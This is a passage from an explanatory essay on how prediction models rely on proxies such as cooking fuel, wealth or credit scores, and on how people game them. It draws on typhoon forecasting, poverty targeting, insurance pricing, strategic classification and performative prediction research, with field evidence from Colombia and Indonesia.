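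These figures do not show that wealth can replace roof counts as a predictor. The 12-feature versions had neither roof counts nor a wealth index and still did almost as well as the local one, so there was little lost accuracy for wealth to restore. The index was also added along with other features, including the share of houses destroyed in the previous five years, which may carry more information about weak roofs than wealth does. Kooshki Forooshani and colleagues did not report a version that replaced only the roof counts with the index, which would test this directly. A municipality's total of light roofs also does not identify which houses have them. Roofs might matter a great deal for a single house and still add little to a forecast for a whole municipality once the model has the wind speed.

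The researchers examined how much each feature moved the predictions of the 18-feature model. Wind and rain mattered most. The wealth index mattered less, but it clearly raised predicted damage in poorer areas. Either weaker houses or more exposed land in those areas could explain this pattern.

Randomly splitting the data makes all these versions look better than they would in use, because municipalities hit by the same typhoon end up in both the training and test data. In a stricter test, Kooshki Forooshani and colleagues trained on 27 typhoons, predicted the next one, added it to the training data, and repeated this until they had predicted all 12 remaining typhoons. The lead over simply using the historical average nearly disappeared, with errors of 2.74 for the local version, 2.55 for the two-stage version and 2.85 for the average. These 12 typhoons did less damage, so the errors are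 not comparable with those in the table.

The average is still useless to the Red Cross because it never predicts that a municipality will lose more than a tenth of its houses. In tests that left out one typhoon at a time, municipalities lost more than a tenth in 447 cases. The local version predicted 254 of these and the two-stage version 295, with about 170 false alarms each. The version without roof data was therefore at least as good as the one with it for deciding where to send kits. But it would not help decide whether the kits are worth buying, because strengthening every house in a municipality would change neither its wealth index nor the predicted damage.

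### Finding poor households

Governments and aid agencies use proxies similarly when they cannot observe who is poor. Few people in poor countries have payslips or tax returns, and measuring a household's consumption means asking about everything it ate, bought and grew. A proxy means test avoids most of that work. Researchers survey a sample of households, recording consumption and traits a visitor can see, such as the floor, the toilet and the number of rooms. They fit a formula that predicts consumption, usually its logarithm, from these traits. For the remaining households, officials record only the traits, apply the formula, and give aid to those whose predicted consumption falls below a cutoff.

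In 2005, Indonesia's statistics office used cooking fuel as one of 14 indicators of poverty for a cash transfer. Others included a home's walls, floor and source of drinking water. If the aim is to find poor families, it doesn't matter that burning firewood does not make a family poor.

The larger objection is that proxy means tests are inaccurate. Their formulas typically explain about half of the variation in consumption between households. If the logarithm of consumption and the formula's predictions both follow a bell curve, and a programme has room for a fifth of all households, a formula that explains half of the variation would reach about 57% of the poorest fifth, compared with 20% for a lottery. The exclusion error, the share of people entitled to the benefit whom the rule misses, would be 43%. A formula that explained 40% of the variation would reach about 52% of the poorest fifth,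 and one that explained 60% would reach about 62%.

Whether that is good enough depends on the alternatives. Togo had no registry of household traits when its government wanted to send cash to poor people during the Covid-19 pandemic. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting of Humanitarian Assistance*, trained a model to predict poverty from records of mobile phone use. Using its predictions would have reached 47% of the poor, compared with 33% if the government had picked the poorest areas.

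This comparison is the most favorable to the phone model. The government had considered more than one way of choosing areas, and the model reduced exclusion errors by 4% to 21%, depending on which one it was compared with. The 4% is relative to the best geographic option, which would have reached about 45% of the poor, almost as many as the phone model. Aiken and colleagues also compared the model with methods that require a full registry, and its exclusion errors were 9% to 35% higher than theirs. Togo could not have used those methods because it had no such registry.

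A proxy means test was feasible in Bangladesh, and it identified 52% of the poor, compared with 32% for phone data. The higher figure for phone data in Togo, 47%, does not by itself show that phone records are more informative there, because a programme that covers a larger share of the population will reach more of the poor by chance. The order of the methods within each country makes sense, because phone records are a weaker sign of poverty than a home visit. They become attractive when there is no time or money for visits.

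### How a proxy decays when nobody games it

The formula for a proxy means test comes from a survey taken at one time, and the link between a trait and poverty can change afterwards. For example, India's Pradhan Mantri Ujjwala Yojana scheme has given more than 100 million poor households subsidised connections for bottled gas since 2016. Many of them still burn wood for much of their cooking, because wood can be free and every refill of gas costs money. In older data, a gas connection suggested that a family had money to spare. A formula trained on those data would now rate many poor families as better off than they are, and some would lose aid even though they did not take the gas to mislead anyone. A formula that used a household's main cooking fuel instead of its gas connection would make fewer of these mistakes, though it would depend more on what people say.

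In Disasterland, changing the stoves in 15% of all homes is enough to erase the proxy's benefit. Suppose the government gives electric stoves to 150 of the 400 poor gas homes to make the air cleaner, and the insurer keeps using its old predictions of 680 for gas and 440 for electric. The expected loss for these 150 homes is still 760 each, because seven in ten have weak roofs, but the insurer now predicts only 440. Its total premiums fall by 150 × 240 = 36,000, or about 6% of expected losses. The average squared error rises from 144,000 to 158,400, exactly what it would be if the insurer ignored cooking fuel and predicted 560 for everyone.

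Retraining the model would make premiums cover losses again, on average. About 56% of the gas homes and 39% of the electric ones now have weak roofs, so the new model would put a weight of about 132 on gas instead of 240. Cooking fuel would still be somewhat informative. To find the new weight, though, the insurer would have to collect new data on damage or roofs.

A proxy can also reflect how people keep records. *Global Sub-national Impact-based Forecasting for Tropical Cyclones Using Open Data* (Moss, Mejova and colleagues, 2026) extended the Philippine approach to the whole world, using 780 past storms. The researchers left out socio-economic vulnerability because they could find no measure that covered every country. One candidate, an index of human development, was missing for 19 of the 72 countries in their data. Instead, they included the number of damaging storms each place had reported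 in the previous five years, and this count became the dominant feature in both stages of their model.

Recorded past storms may indicate fragile houses and exposed coasts, but they may also reflect good disaster reporting. Moss and colleagues warn that places with good reporting will get higher predictions whatever their physical risk, and that predictions may be too low where reports are scarce. Testing the model on past storms might not expose the problem, because the same reports supply the damage figures it has to predict. A country that began to report properly would appear to become more dangerous even if its storms and houses stayed the same. Moss and colleagues also tested a version without this feature, and suggest that it may be preferable where fairness between places with good and poor reporting matters.

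### Credit scores and home insurance

American home insurers do something similar to the insurer in Disasterland. In most states, they can base premiums partly on a credit-based insurance score, which summarises how a customer has handled debts. California, Maryland and Massachusetts do not allow this for home insurance. Paying a credit card bill on time does not make a roof any stronger, so the score, like the stove, seems to be a proxy that causes nothing.

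Insurers defend using credit scores because, they say, customers with low scores cost more in claims, even after accounting for other things the insurer knows. If so, a ban would shift part of that cost to customers with high scores, who would then pay more than their own policies are expected to cost. Consumer groups reply that using the scores punishes people for illness, divorce or a lost job, and that low scores are more common among poor and Black customers. They also object that a family with a low score in a sound house can pay far more than its neighbours for the same protection.

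Insurers argue that the score predicts claims, but a critic can accept the correlation and still object to charging people for it. The score may be a proxy for poor maintenance or for readiness to claim. Someone short of money may put off mending a roof, or may claim for a small leak that a richer neighbour would pay to fix. Insurers pay only for damage that is claimed, so readiness to claim belongs in their forecasts, but charging for it is harder to justify to customers who have never claimed.

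The distinction affects what an insurer could use instead. If the score mostly reflects neglected roofs, inspections or aerial photographs could replace much of it, and owners would benefit from making repairs. If it mostly reflects how readily people claim, the score would still have some predictive value even if the insurer knew the exact condition of the roof.

### Would causal features alone be safer?

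A natural response to these problems is to use only features that affect the target. A model built on roof strength and wind speed should keep working when people change their stoves, move to another province or get a free gas cylinder. Theory supports this if the model includes every direct cause of the target and the way these causes produce the target stays the same. The causal weights then give the smallest possible worst-case error, however far the features shift.

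Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on real data. For 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, including predicting poverty and the use of food stamps, they trained models on some populations and tested them on others. In the diabetes task, the populations were racial groups. They used earlier research to sort the features by their relation to the target. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, they counted only four as clearly causal, among them education and having smoked in the past. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features also included obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but which a diagnosis may also change. Another six, including high blood pressure, were more likely results of diabetes than causes.

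In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate on both familiar and new populations, allowing for the margin of error. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy on moving to a new population, and significantly more in seven tasks. The one exception was predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model lost less because it predicted the most common outcome for everybody. In the five tasks that had features caused by the target, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy on new populations. Methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

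Nastl and Hardt also checked whether putting a few features in the wrong group could explain the result. They moved single features between groups and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. The result held except in the task of predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved predictions for new schools. Since the skill surely affects the answer, this exception does not support the case for causal features.

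Part of the explanation is that the strict causal models used very few features, such as five out of 7,491 for predicting deaths in hospital. In seven of the 16 tasks, they did hardly more than predict the most common answer. In 15 tasks, models using the wider group of features lost about as much performance on moving to a new population as models using all features. So the experiments are better evidence that discarding information worsens predictions than that causal relationships are unstable. In Disasterland, an extreme case, an insurer without roof data that also dropped cooking fuel would have to charge everyone the same premium.

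The populations in these tests also differed for ordinary reasons, such as history and geography, and not because anyone had changed a feature to get a better prediction. People who game a model change the features that carry weight and are easy to change, which is about the worst kind of shift for the model's accuracy. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, the causal features gave the best predictions only under a strong shift, and their real data evidently contained no shift that strong. An insurer whose customers are all buying stoves might well face one. The study is therefore a good argument against dropping proxies in general, but it gives little reason to trust them under gaming. Nastl and Hardt themselves suggest that causal methods may prove useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, the case behind the asthma rule.

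In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out, for linear models, when knowledge of causes helps a decision-maker that has plenty of old data but only a few cases from the new setting. The decision-maker has several models from the old data, each using a different set of features whose relationship to the target might have stayed the same, and must use the new cases to choose among them. They prove that this works if the best model beats the others by at least about log(k)/n, where k is the number of models and n the number of new cases. Below that margin, no method can reliably tell which model to use, even with unlimited old data.

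Causal knowledge is most valuable when a lot has changed, because large shifts produce large margins. As a rough example, the old model's predictions are 120 too high in the neighbouring province where every home has a gas stove, which adds 120² = 14,400 to the average squared error. If each home's loss were either 1,000 or 200, the insurer could detect a gap of 120 fairly reliably from the records of about 45 homes. Detecting a gap of 12 would take about 4,400 homes, but an error that small would do little harm, and the insurer could keep using cooking fuel in the meantime.

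### When a proxy is defensible

A proxy is easiest to defend when a decision depends only on what will happen. For example, if the Red Cross wants to send kits to the towns where a typhoon will probably destroy the most houses, it can use poverty to predict the damage without knowing whether poverty weakens roofs or is merely more common near exposed coasts. But even a very accurate forecast is not enough to judge whether the kits work.

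Whether a proxy is worth using also depends on what else the decision-maker could have measured. In Disasterland, cooking fuel removes 9% of the squared error, and an accurate inspection of the roof would remove all of it. An insurer that renews its policies for decades would find it hard to justify never inspecting the roofs. Togo's government had much less choice because it had no registry and people needed money quickly.

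A defensible proxy needs regular checks against the thing it replaces, because the link between them can fade. Each year, the insurer could inspect the roofs of 200 randomly chosen gas homes and 200 electric ones, which would cost far less than inspecting every home. This would measure the difference in weak roofs to within about nine percentage points, enough to notice a fall from 30 points to 16 after the government gave away its stoves. The sample has to be random, since looking only at customers who complain or file claims would distort the result.

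Predictions that are right on average can still be badly wrong for particular people. Of the 500 gas homes in the original example, 200 have strong roofs, and their owners pay 680 for an expected loss of 200. The insurer could let them send in proof that their roofs are strong. In a benefit programme, the same kind of error leaves a poor family without help, which is a reason to use a proxy for a first selection and not for the final decision. The Philippine scheme partly does this, since it uses the model to pick municipalities and local committees then choose who takes part.

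The remaining condition is that people have little to gain from changing the proxy. A town can't lower its wind speed to influence a typhoon forecast, and has no reason to. But the insurer's prices make an electric stove a good investment, because one that costs 1,200 and saves 240 a year pays for itself in five years.

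## What does a learned proxy reward people for doing?

If an electric stove costs 1,200 and lasts six years, switching from gas costs an owner 200 a year and saves 240 in premium. Strengthening a weak roof costs 500 a year and prevents 800 a year of expected storm damage. It earns no discount, though, because the insurer has no data on roofs. The owner of a gas home with a weak roof therefore faces these annual amounts:

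| Action | Premium | Cost of the work | Owner pays | Expected storm damage | Damage plus work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 680 | 0 | 680 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switch to electricity | 440 | 200 | 640 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Strengthen the roof | 680 | 500 | 1,180 | 200 | 700 |
| Do both | 440 | 700 | 1,140 | 200 | 900 |

The last column includes the storm damage no matter who pays. By that measure, strengthening the roof is the best choice and switching stoves is the worst. The owner, who is insured against the damage and pays only for the premium and the work, would rank the four options in the opposite order. If the policy left part of the damage to the owner, strengthening the roof would become more attractive, but it would pay only if the owner's share were more than 62.5%.

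### Who pays for the stoves

Suppose 250 of the 500 gas homes switch, regardless of the state of their roofs, and the insurer later retrains its model and changes its prices.

| Stage | Gas homes | Electric homes | Gas premium | Electric premium | Total premiums | Total expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone switches | 500 | 500 | 680 | 440 | 560,000 | 560,000 |
| After switching, at the old prices | 250 | 750 | 680 | 440 | 500,000 | 560,000 |
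| After repricing | 250 | 750 | 680 | 520 | 560,000 | 560,000 |

At the old prices, the insurer is short by 60,000 a year. The switchers save that amount in premiums but spend 50,000 on stoves that make no home safer, so they are only 10,000 better off.

When the insurer retrains, it finds weak roofs in 300 of the 750 electric homes, or 40%, and raises their premium to 520. The gas premium stays at 680 because 60% of the remaining gas homes have weak roofs. The 500 households that always used electricity now pay 80 more each, or 40,000 in total, although nothing about their homes has changed. The households that switched each save 160 a year in premiums but pay 200 for the stove, so together they lose 10,000. These two groups now bear the whole cost of the stoves, and no other household with gas has a reason to switch.

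An owner who foresaw the new prices would have kept the gas stove. But a single household has almost no effect on the prices, so it can gain by getting rid of its gas stove as long as few others do.

### Strategic classification

Strategic classification is the study of prediction rules applied to people who know the rule and adjust their features to it. Hardt and colleagues describe it as a game in which the decision-maker moves first by publishing a rule, and people then respond. Their model uses these symbols:

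- x is a person's original set of features, drawn from a population with distribution D.
- h(x) is the truth about that person, either 1 (deserves acceptance) or −1 (does not).
- f(y) is the rule's verdict on someone who presents features y, again 1 or −1.
- c(x, y) is the manipulation cost of changing features x into features y.
- Δ(x) is the set of features the person finally presents.

Each person chooses Δ(x) to be the y that maximises

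f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from −1 to 1 is worth 2, so a rejected person changes features only if some accepted set of features costs less than 2 to reach, and everyone else stays put. The decision-maker can predict these changes and wants the rule f that makes f(Δ(x)) equal h(x) as often as possible. The insurer sets a price instead of accepting or rejecting, so an owner minimises the premium plus the manipulation cost, and switches stoves because 240 is more than 200.

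The truth h(x) depends on the original features, so nothing people do in this game can make them more deserving. This assumption fits the stoves well but leaves out roof repairs. The model is useful for designing rules that resist gaming, but it can't show whether a rule encourages anything worthwhile.

Gaming of this kind need not make good rules much harder to learn. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) prove that if each person can switch to at most k other sets of features, any family of rules learnable from ordinary data remains learnable when people game the rules. The number of examples needed grows only by a factor of about log k. Without a limit on people's options, even very simple families of rules can become impossible to learn.

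### When can a rule draw effort into improvement?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allow for effort that the decision-maker wants to encourage. A person has a fixed budget of effort and spends an amount x₁ on action 1, x₂ on action 2, and so on. The decision-maker can't observe these actions, only the features they produce. Feature i has the value

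Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …)

where αⱼᵢ is how strongly action j raises feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The decision-maker turns the features into a score that never falls when they all rise, and the person divides the effort to get the highest score.

Their main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. A student can cheat on the test, copy the homework, or study, which helps with both. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only one of the two counted, cheating or copying would earn points faster than studying. But if both count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3, so the student studies.

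The teacher can't always weight the test and homework so that studying is the better choice. It is possible here because matching an hour of studying takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, which is more than an hour in total. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could match it in 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of an hour and use the remaining time to gain more points. No weighting could then make studying the better choice.

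Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, some scoring rule makes it optimal to put all effort into a given action if and only if no mix of actions raises every feature at least as much for less effort. They prove a similar condition for combinations of actions. Whenever such a rule exists, a weighted sum of the features also works. The size of the budget and the diminishing returns affect which weights are needed, but not whether suitable weights exist.

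In Disasterland, the insurer's only feature is cooking fuel, which roof work doesn't change. A new roof therefore does no more for an owner's score than doing nothing, so the insurer can't reward roof work however it prices stoves. If the insurer inspected roofs and tracked storm claims, it would be more like the teacher. An owner might hide rust from an inspector or leave some damage unreported, but a sound roof would improve both records.

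The reward also has to exceed the cost of the work. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's main model, people always spend their whole budget, so only the relative rewards matter, but an owner can keep the money. Measurement error weakens the reward for strengthening a roof. When inspectors misjudge one roof in five, the linear model trained on their reports puts a weight of 448 on a reported weak roof. Strengthening a roof lowers the chance of a bad report from 80% to 20%, so the owner can expect to save 0.6 × 448 = 269 a year, well below the 500 it costs. When inspectors misjudge one roof in twenty, the weight is about 705 and the expected saving is about 635, which is more than the cost.

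Some rules encourage people to act in ways that hurt them. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks on a child-welfare tool whose risk score includes a family's past use of public services, such as food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argues that such a tool could lead families to avoid help for fear of being labelled high-risk.

Their theorem assumes that the decision-maker knows how each action affects each feature, and that people know the rule and respond to it as well as possible. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies pass-or-fail rules and people who may misunderstand either the rule or how their actions affect their features.

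### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

An insurer that wants to reward improvement must know which features to reward. Miller and colleagues measure the improvement that a rule f produces as

I(f) = average target after people respond to f − average target before

with the target defined so that higher is better. They call a rule one that encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and one that encourages gaming otherwise. For the stove discount it is zero.

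What a rule rewards depends on how easily people can make different changes as well as on cause and effect, so checking whether the rule uses only causal features is not enough. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample in which feature X causes the target, the target causes feature Z, and the rule depends only on Z. If changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people who want a better score will change both, and the target improves. In Disasterland, this could happen if a government grant offered an electric stove and a stronger roof together for 150 a year, when a stove alone costs 200. Owners who wanted the stove discount would take the package and get the stronger roof too.

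Their main theorem shows that a general method for designing good incentives would also be a method for discovering causes. Suppose a consultant, given data and a list of how hard each variable is to change, always either supplies a rule that produces improvement or correctly reports that none exists. An employer knows that open-source contributions and engineering skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other. The employer asks for a rule that improves skill when contributions are the only thing applicants can feasibly change. If contributing builds skill, such a rule exists and the consultant supplies it. If skill leads people to contribute, no rule can work and the consultant reports failure. Either answer tells the employer which causes the other. By asking one such question for every direct link, the employer could work out the direction of causation among any number of variables.

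Data on who contributes and who is skilled generally can't show the direction of causation, so the consultant needs another source of causal knowledge. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. This is true in many standard models but not all. For example, a feature might make outcomes more variable without raising their average.

Miller and colleagues stress that they have not shown that good incentives are impossible. An insurer could strengthen some randomly chosen roofs and compare the damage, or ask an engineer. It could also find a good rule by luck, because the theorem concerns methods that succeed on every problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is consistent with this, since it assumes knowledge of how each action affects each feature, which is causal knowledge.

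Some earlier models avoided the problem by assuming that a change costs more the more it improves the target, and costs nothing if it does not improve it. In Disasterland, this would mean that electric stoves are free, because they do not improve the target. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such costs from data also requires causal knowledge.

### Does retraining settle?

In the example above, the insurer retrained once and the switching stopped. In other cases, each new price may prompt a new response. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this cycle in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if using it changes the data it is supposed to predict. This happens when people game a model, but also when a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

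They write θ for the model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when the decision-maker uses those weights. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z. The quantity to keep low is the performative risk,

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

It is hard to minimise because θ appears twice, once in the predictions and once in the population. Ordinary retraining ignores the second effect. It takes the cases produced by the current weights θₜ and finds the weights that fit them best:

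θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₜ)

Retraining has settled when this step returns the weights it started with. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

Both outcomes can occur in the stove example if owners rent their stoves by the year and so can switch back. Suppose that 250 gas homes can switch, and that 60% of those that do have weak roofs, as usual. When s homes have switched, the gap between the gas and electric premiums after retraining is 120,000 / (500 + s). If every home's cost is exactly 200, all 250 switch when the gap is 240. The gap then falls to 160, all 250 switch back, the gap returns to 240, and the cycle repeats forever.

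Suppose the yearly cost of switching varies evenly across homes from 100 to 350, so that one more home switches for each extra unit of discount. At a gap of 240, 140 homes switch, and the gap falls to about 188. Switching is then worthwhile for only 88 homes, and the gap rises to 204. It then falls to 199 and settles at 200, with 100 homes using electric stoves to save money. Each swing is about a third as large as the one before. If more than three homes switched for each extra unit of discount near that point, the swings would grow.

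Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε is how far the data shift for a given change in the weights, γ is how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. After each round of retraining, the distance to the stable model is then at most εβ/γ times what it was before. In plain terms, people must not react too strongly to small changes in the model. The conditions are needed in the sense that retraining can fail to settle if any one of them is missing.

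Later work extends the result. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the condition on the loss's curvature in the weights with one on its curvature in the predictions, which is easier to satisfy for neural networks. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining can settle in more cases, and more quickly, when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the stove example with identical costs, if the insurer trained on all past years, the gap would approach 200 instead of jumping between 240 and 160.

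A stable model can still reward people for doing something useless. When the gap settles at 200, the predictions for gas and electric homes are correct on average, but 100 households each spend an average of 150 a year on stoves that make nobody safer. Households that always used electricity pay 480 instead of 440.

A stable model is also not necessarily the most accurate one. At the stable gap of 200, the average squared error is 148,800. If the insurer fixed the gap at 150, only 50 homes would switch and the error would fall to its minimum of about 147,800. The data would then support a gap of 218, so retraining would move the insurer away from the gap with the lowest error. The two errors differ by less than 1% in this example. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the best model are close together whenever people's responses are weak and the loss is well behaved.

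### Causal features when people respond

In Nastl and Hardt's experiments, causal features alone predicted worse than all features together, but the experiments involved no gaming. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) analyzes theoretically what happens when people respond to the model. In its setup, some features cause the outcome, while others are linked to it only through an unmeasured confounder. Each person will use up to a budget δ to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

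They prove that a rule using only causal features can classify everyone correctly once people have responded to it. Suppose an insurer offers a discount for homes that will survive the next big storm, and scores roofs from 0 to 10. A home on a sheltered site needs a score of 6 and one on an exposed site needs 8, but the insurer can't tell the sites apart. If it requires a score of 8 and every owner can afford an improvement of two points, all owners with scores between 6 and 8 will strengthen their roofs to 8, and their homes will survive. Owners below 6 can't reach 8, so they leave their roofs as they are, and their homes would fail on any site. The insurer is then right about everyone. If owners become willing to spend more, some of those below 6 will also reach 8, and the insurer will still be right.

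If owners could raise their scores by only one point, this would no longer work. A sheltered home with a score of 6.5 would survive the storm, but its owner couldn't reach 8 and the insurer would wrongly refuse the discount. The theorem requires that the confounder matters only within a limited range, that everyone in that range can leave it, and that the causal features and the confounder together fully determine the outcome. Góis and colleagues acknowledge the first two requirements as limitations. The third would not hold for an actual insurer, because storm damage also involves luck.

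Their other main result allows for chance and concerns a model trained on data from before people responded. The model's expected loss has an upper limit, however people change their features, if it uses only causal features, but not if it also uses spurious ones. This guarantee covers the worst case, and a causal model can still be less accurate when people respond only a little. In simulations with one causal and one spurious feature, the best rule gave the spurious feature some weight when budgets were small, and that weight gradually fell to zero as budgets grew. This fits both Nastl and Hardt's findings and the usual worry about gaming.

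Góis and colleagues also ask whether people benefit when an institution starts to anticipate their responses. In the short run they lose, because the rule becomes more demanding and fewer people pass. They may gain in the long run if an undeserved acceptance would have hurt them, as when a borrower gets a home loan by gaming the rule and later loses the home. An undeserved acceptance would do much less harm to a fully insured owner who buys a stove.

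### When people can both game and improve

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the old relationship between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features, without separating causal features from spurious ones. Anyone who moves from features x to features y therefore gets the chance of success that people with features y had in the original data. This is plausible for job training or study. It is wrong for a spurious proxy, because it would predict that a gas home saves 240 a year in storm damage by switching to electricity. Shrivastava and colleagues say that their approach is better suited to features that represent real skills or credentials than to mere signals, and they leave causal models to future work.

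For a rule with a single feature and a pass mark, they prove that the best pass mark is at least as high as the one that ignores people's responses and at most as high as the one that treats every response as gaming. They also prove that, if the relationship between features and outcomes is hard to learn, treating every response as gaming works at least as well for the decision-maker as ignoring responses. This too depends on the old relationship continuing to hold.

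The researchers used four real datasets and one synthetic one to test a method that allows for improvement. It had the lowest error on four of the five. On US census income data, its error rate was 6.4%, compared with 19.5% for a method designed only for gaming and 40.6% for one designed for no response. But the researchers simulated people's responses and drew the new outcomes from the assumed relationship. In the census test, 2,310 of the 2,640 people who changed their features improved, but only in the simulation, and nobody's income was observed to rise.

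Even a decision-maker who knows which actions are gaming may find it hard to choose the best rule. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) describes a model in which the decision-maker chooses a list of criteria and each person meets whichever one is easiest for them. The easiest way to meet the same criterion may be real improvement for one person and gaming for another. Finding the criteria that accept as many deserving people as possible without accepting any undeserving ones is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

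Naggita also ran simulations on three real datasets and one synthetic one. More cautious acceptance rules made far fewer errors after people had responded, but too much caution could lower the number of correct acceptances minus the number of wrong ones.

### Gaming that only some people can afford

A defender of the stove discount might object that some gaming is harmless. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) points out that a firm benefits when qualified people manipulate their features to get past a threshold that would have wrongly excluded them. Gaming can also be informative if the people able to do it are the ones the decision-maker wants. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) criticises the standard assumption that manipulation always hurts the decision-maker, and compares features to the costly signals that economists study, such as a student's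 decision to complete a joint degree.

The objection is sometimes correct. Suppose that, among the original 1,000 homes, only the 100 rich gas households can afford to switch to electricity, and all of them do. Every remaining gas home is poor, and 70% of them have weak roofs, compared with 28% of the 600 electric homes. After retraining, the premiums are 760 for gas and about 427 for electricity. The average squared error falls from 144,000 to about 131,700, so the gaming has made cooking fuel a better predictor of storm damage.

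The owners have still spent 20,000 a year on stoves without strengthening a roof. The insurer also loses 24,000 a year until it reprices, because the rich gas homes had been paying more than their expected losses, which covered part of the poor ones' losses. After repricing, each of the 400 poor gas homes pays 80 more than before, including 120 with strong roofs, which now pay 760 for an expected loss of 200. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) makes a related criticism of economic work on signals, which mostly studies how much information a signal carries. The paper instead examines how manipulation affects the people being judged.

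This kind of sorting also depends on poor households being unable to switch. The gap between the two premiums has risen from 240 to 333 a year, so a poor household that could not justify a stove before may be able to now. Unless switching costs poor households more than 333 a year, for instance because they would have to rewire their kitchens or borrow at high interest, they will start to switch too, and cooking fuel will again become a weaker sign of a good roof.

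## How much do people game such models in practice?

The theory of incentives can't establish whether an owner would really fit an electric stove to end up 40 a year better off. The best field evidence on how people behave comes from aid programmes, health insurance and hiring. Little of it concerns machine-learning models. Most of the rules studied are points formulas or regressions (formulas whose weights a statistician fits to past data), but they also rely on proxies, so they create the same kind of incentive.

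### An altered poverty score in Colombia

In the 1990s, Colombia began a Census of the Poor, known as SISBEN. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and recorded each family's housing, utilities, schooling, income and other traits. A computer program then turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor), using a fixed weighted average rather than a machine-learning model. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and after 2002 the score also determined who received several other benefits.

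Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, far more people had scores just below 47 than just above it, and this gap grew over time. There was no consistent gap at 47 before 1998, or in three household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not decide anybody's benefits.

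The records also suggest that people running the survey falsified some of the answers. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched, so in most places the cheating must have involved false answers rather than lower scores typed in directly. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. They had identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Families lying to interviewers one by one could hardly have produced this pattern.

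Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, about 2% of the records. Of these people, 97% were below the cutoff, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The count is not an estimate of all the manipulation, because they looked for places and months in which many families had almost the same answers. They would have missed an official who changed only an occasional answer, and they may have included some families who really were alike.

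The likely motive was to win votes. The jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been closer. An increase of one standard deviation in political competition was associated with a jump 0.18 standard deviations larger. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another post later. There was weaker evidence that the jump was smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, where cheating was presumably riskier.

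Some politicians used the system even before they knew the formula. Many people at first believed that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the local elections of 1994 and 1997. This was not necessarily corrupt, since the families may have been entitled to an interview anyway. But it means that the response depended on voters' mistaken belief about the rule.

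The bunching below 47 is strong evidence that many scores were false. The evidence that publishing the formula caused the bunching is less direct. Officials everywhere got the formula at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of municipalities without it, and voters were also learning during those years that they needed a low score. The study does not measure whether any family gave up a possession to look poorer.

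### A question about televisions in Indonesia

An experiment in Indonesia measured how much people game such a model. The government uses a proxy means test based on a regression and keeps the weights secret. Every three or four years, interviewers visit the poorer part of the population and ask about housing, family members and possessions. Before the 2015 round, officials held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the answers would help decide who received aid.

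Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, worked with the government to vary the 2015 questionnaire, which reached 25 million households, and randomly assigned the country's 34 provinces to different versions. In some provinces, interviewers asked whether the household had a flat-screen television, and in the others they asked how many rooms it had. They also asked either how many active SIM cards the household had or whether it had a modern toilet. Since 26 of the 29 questions about possessions in the previous round had appeared again in 2015, families could reasonably expect a new question to return in the next round. The formula never used the added questions, but the public could not have known that.

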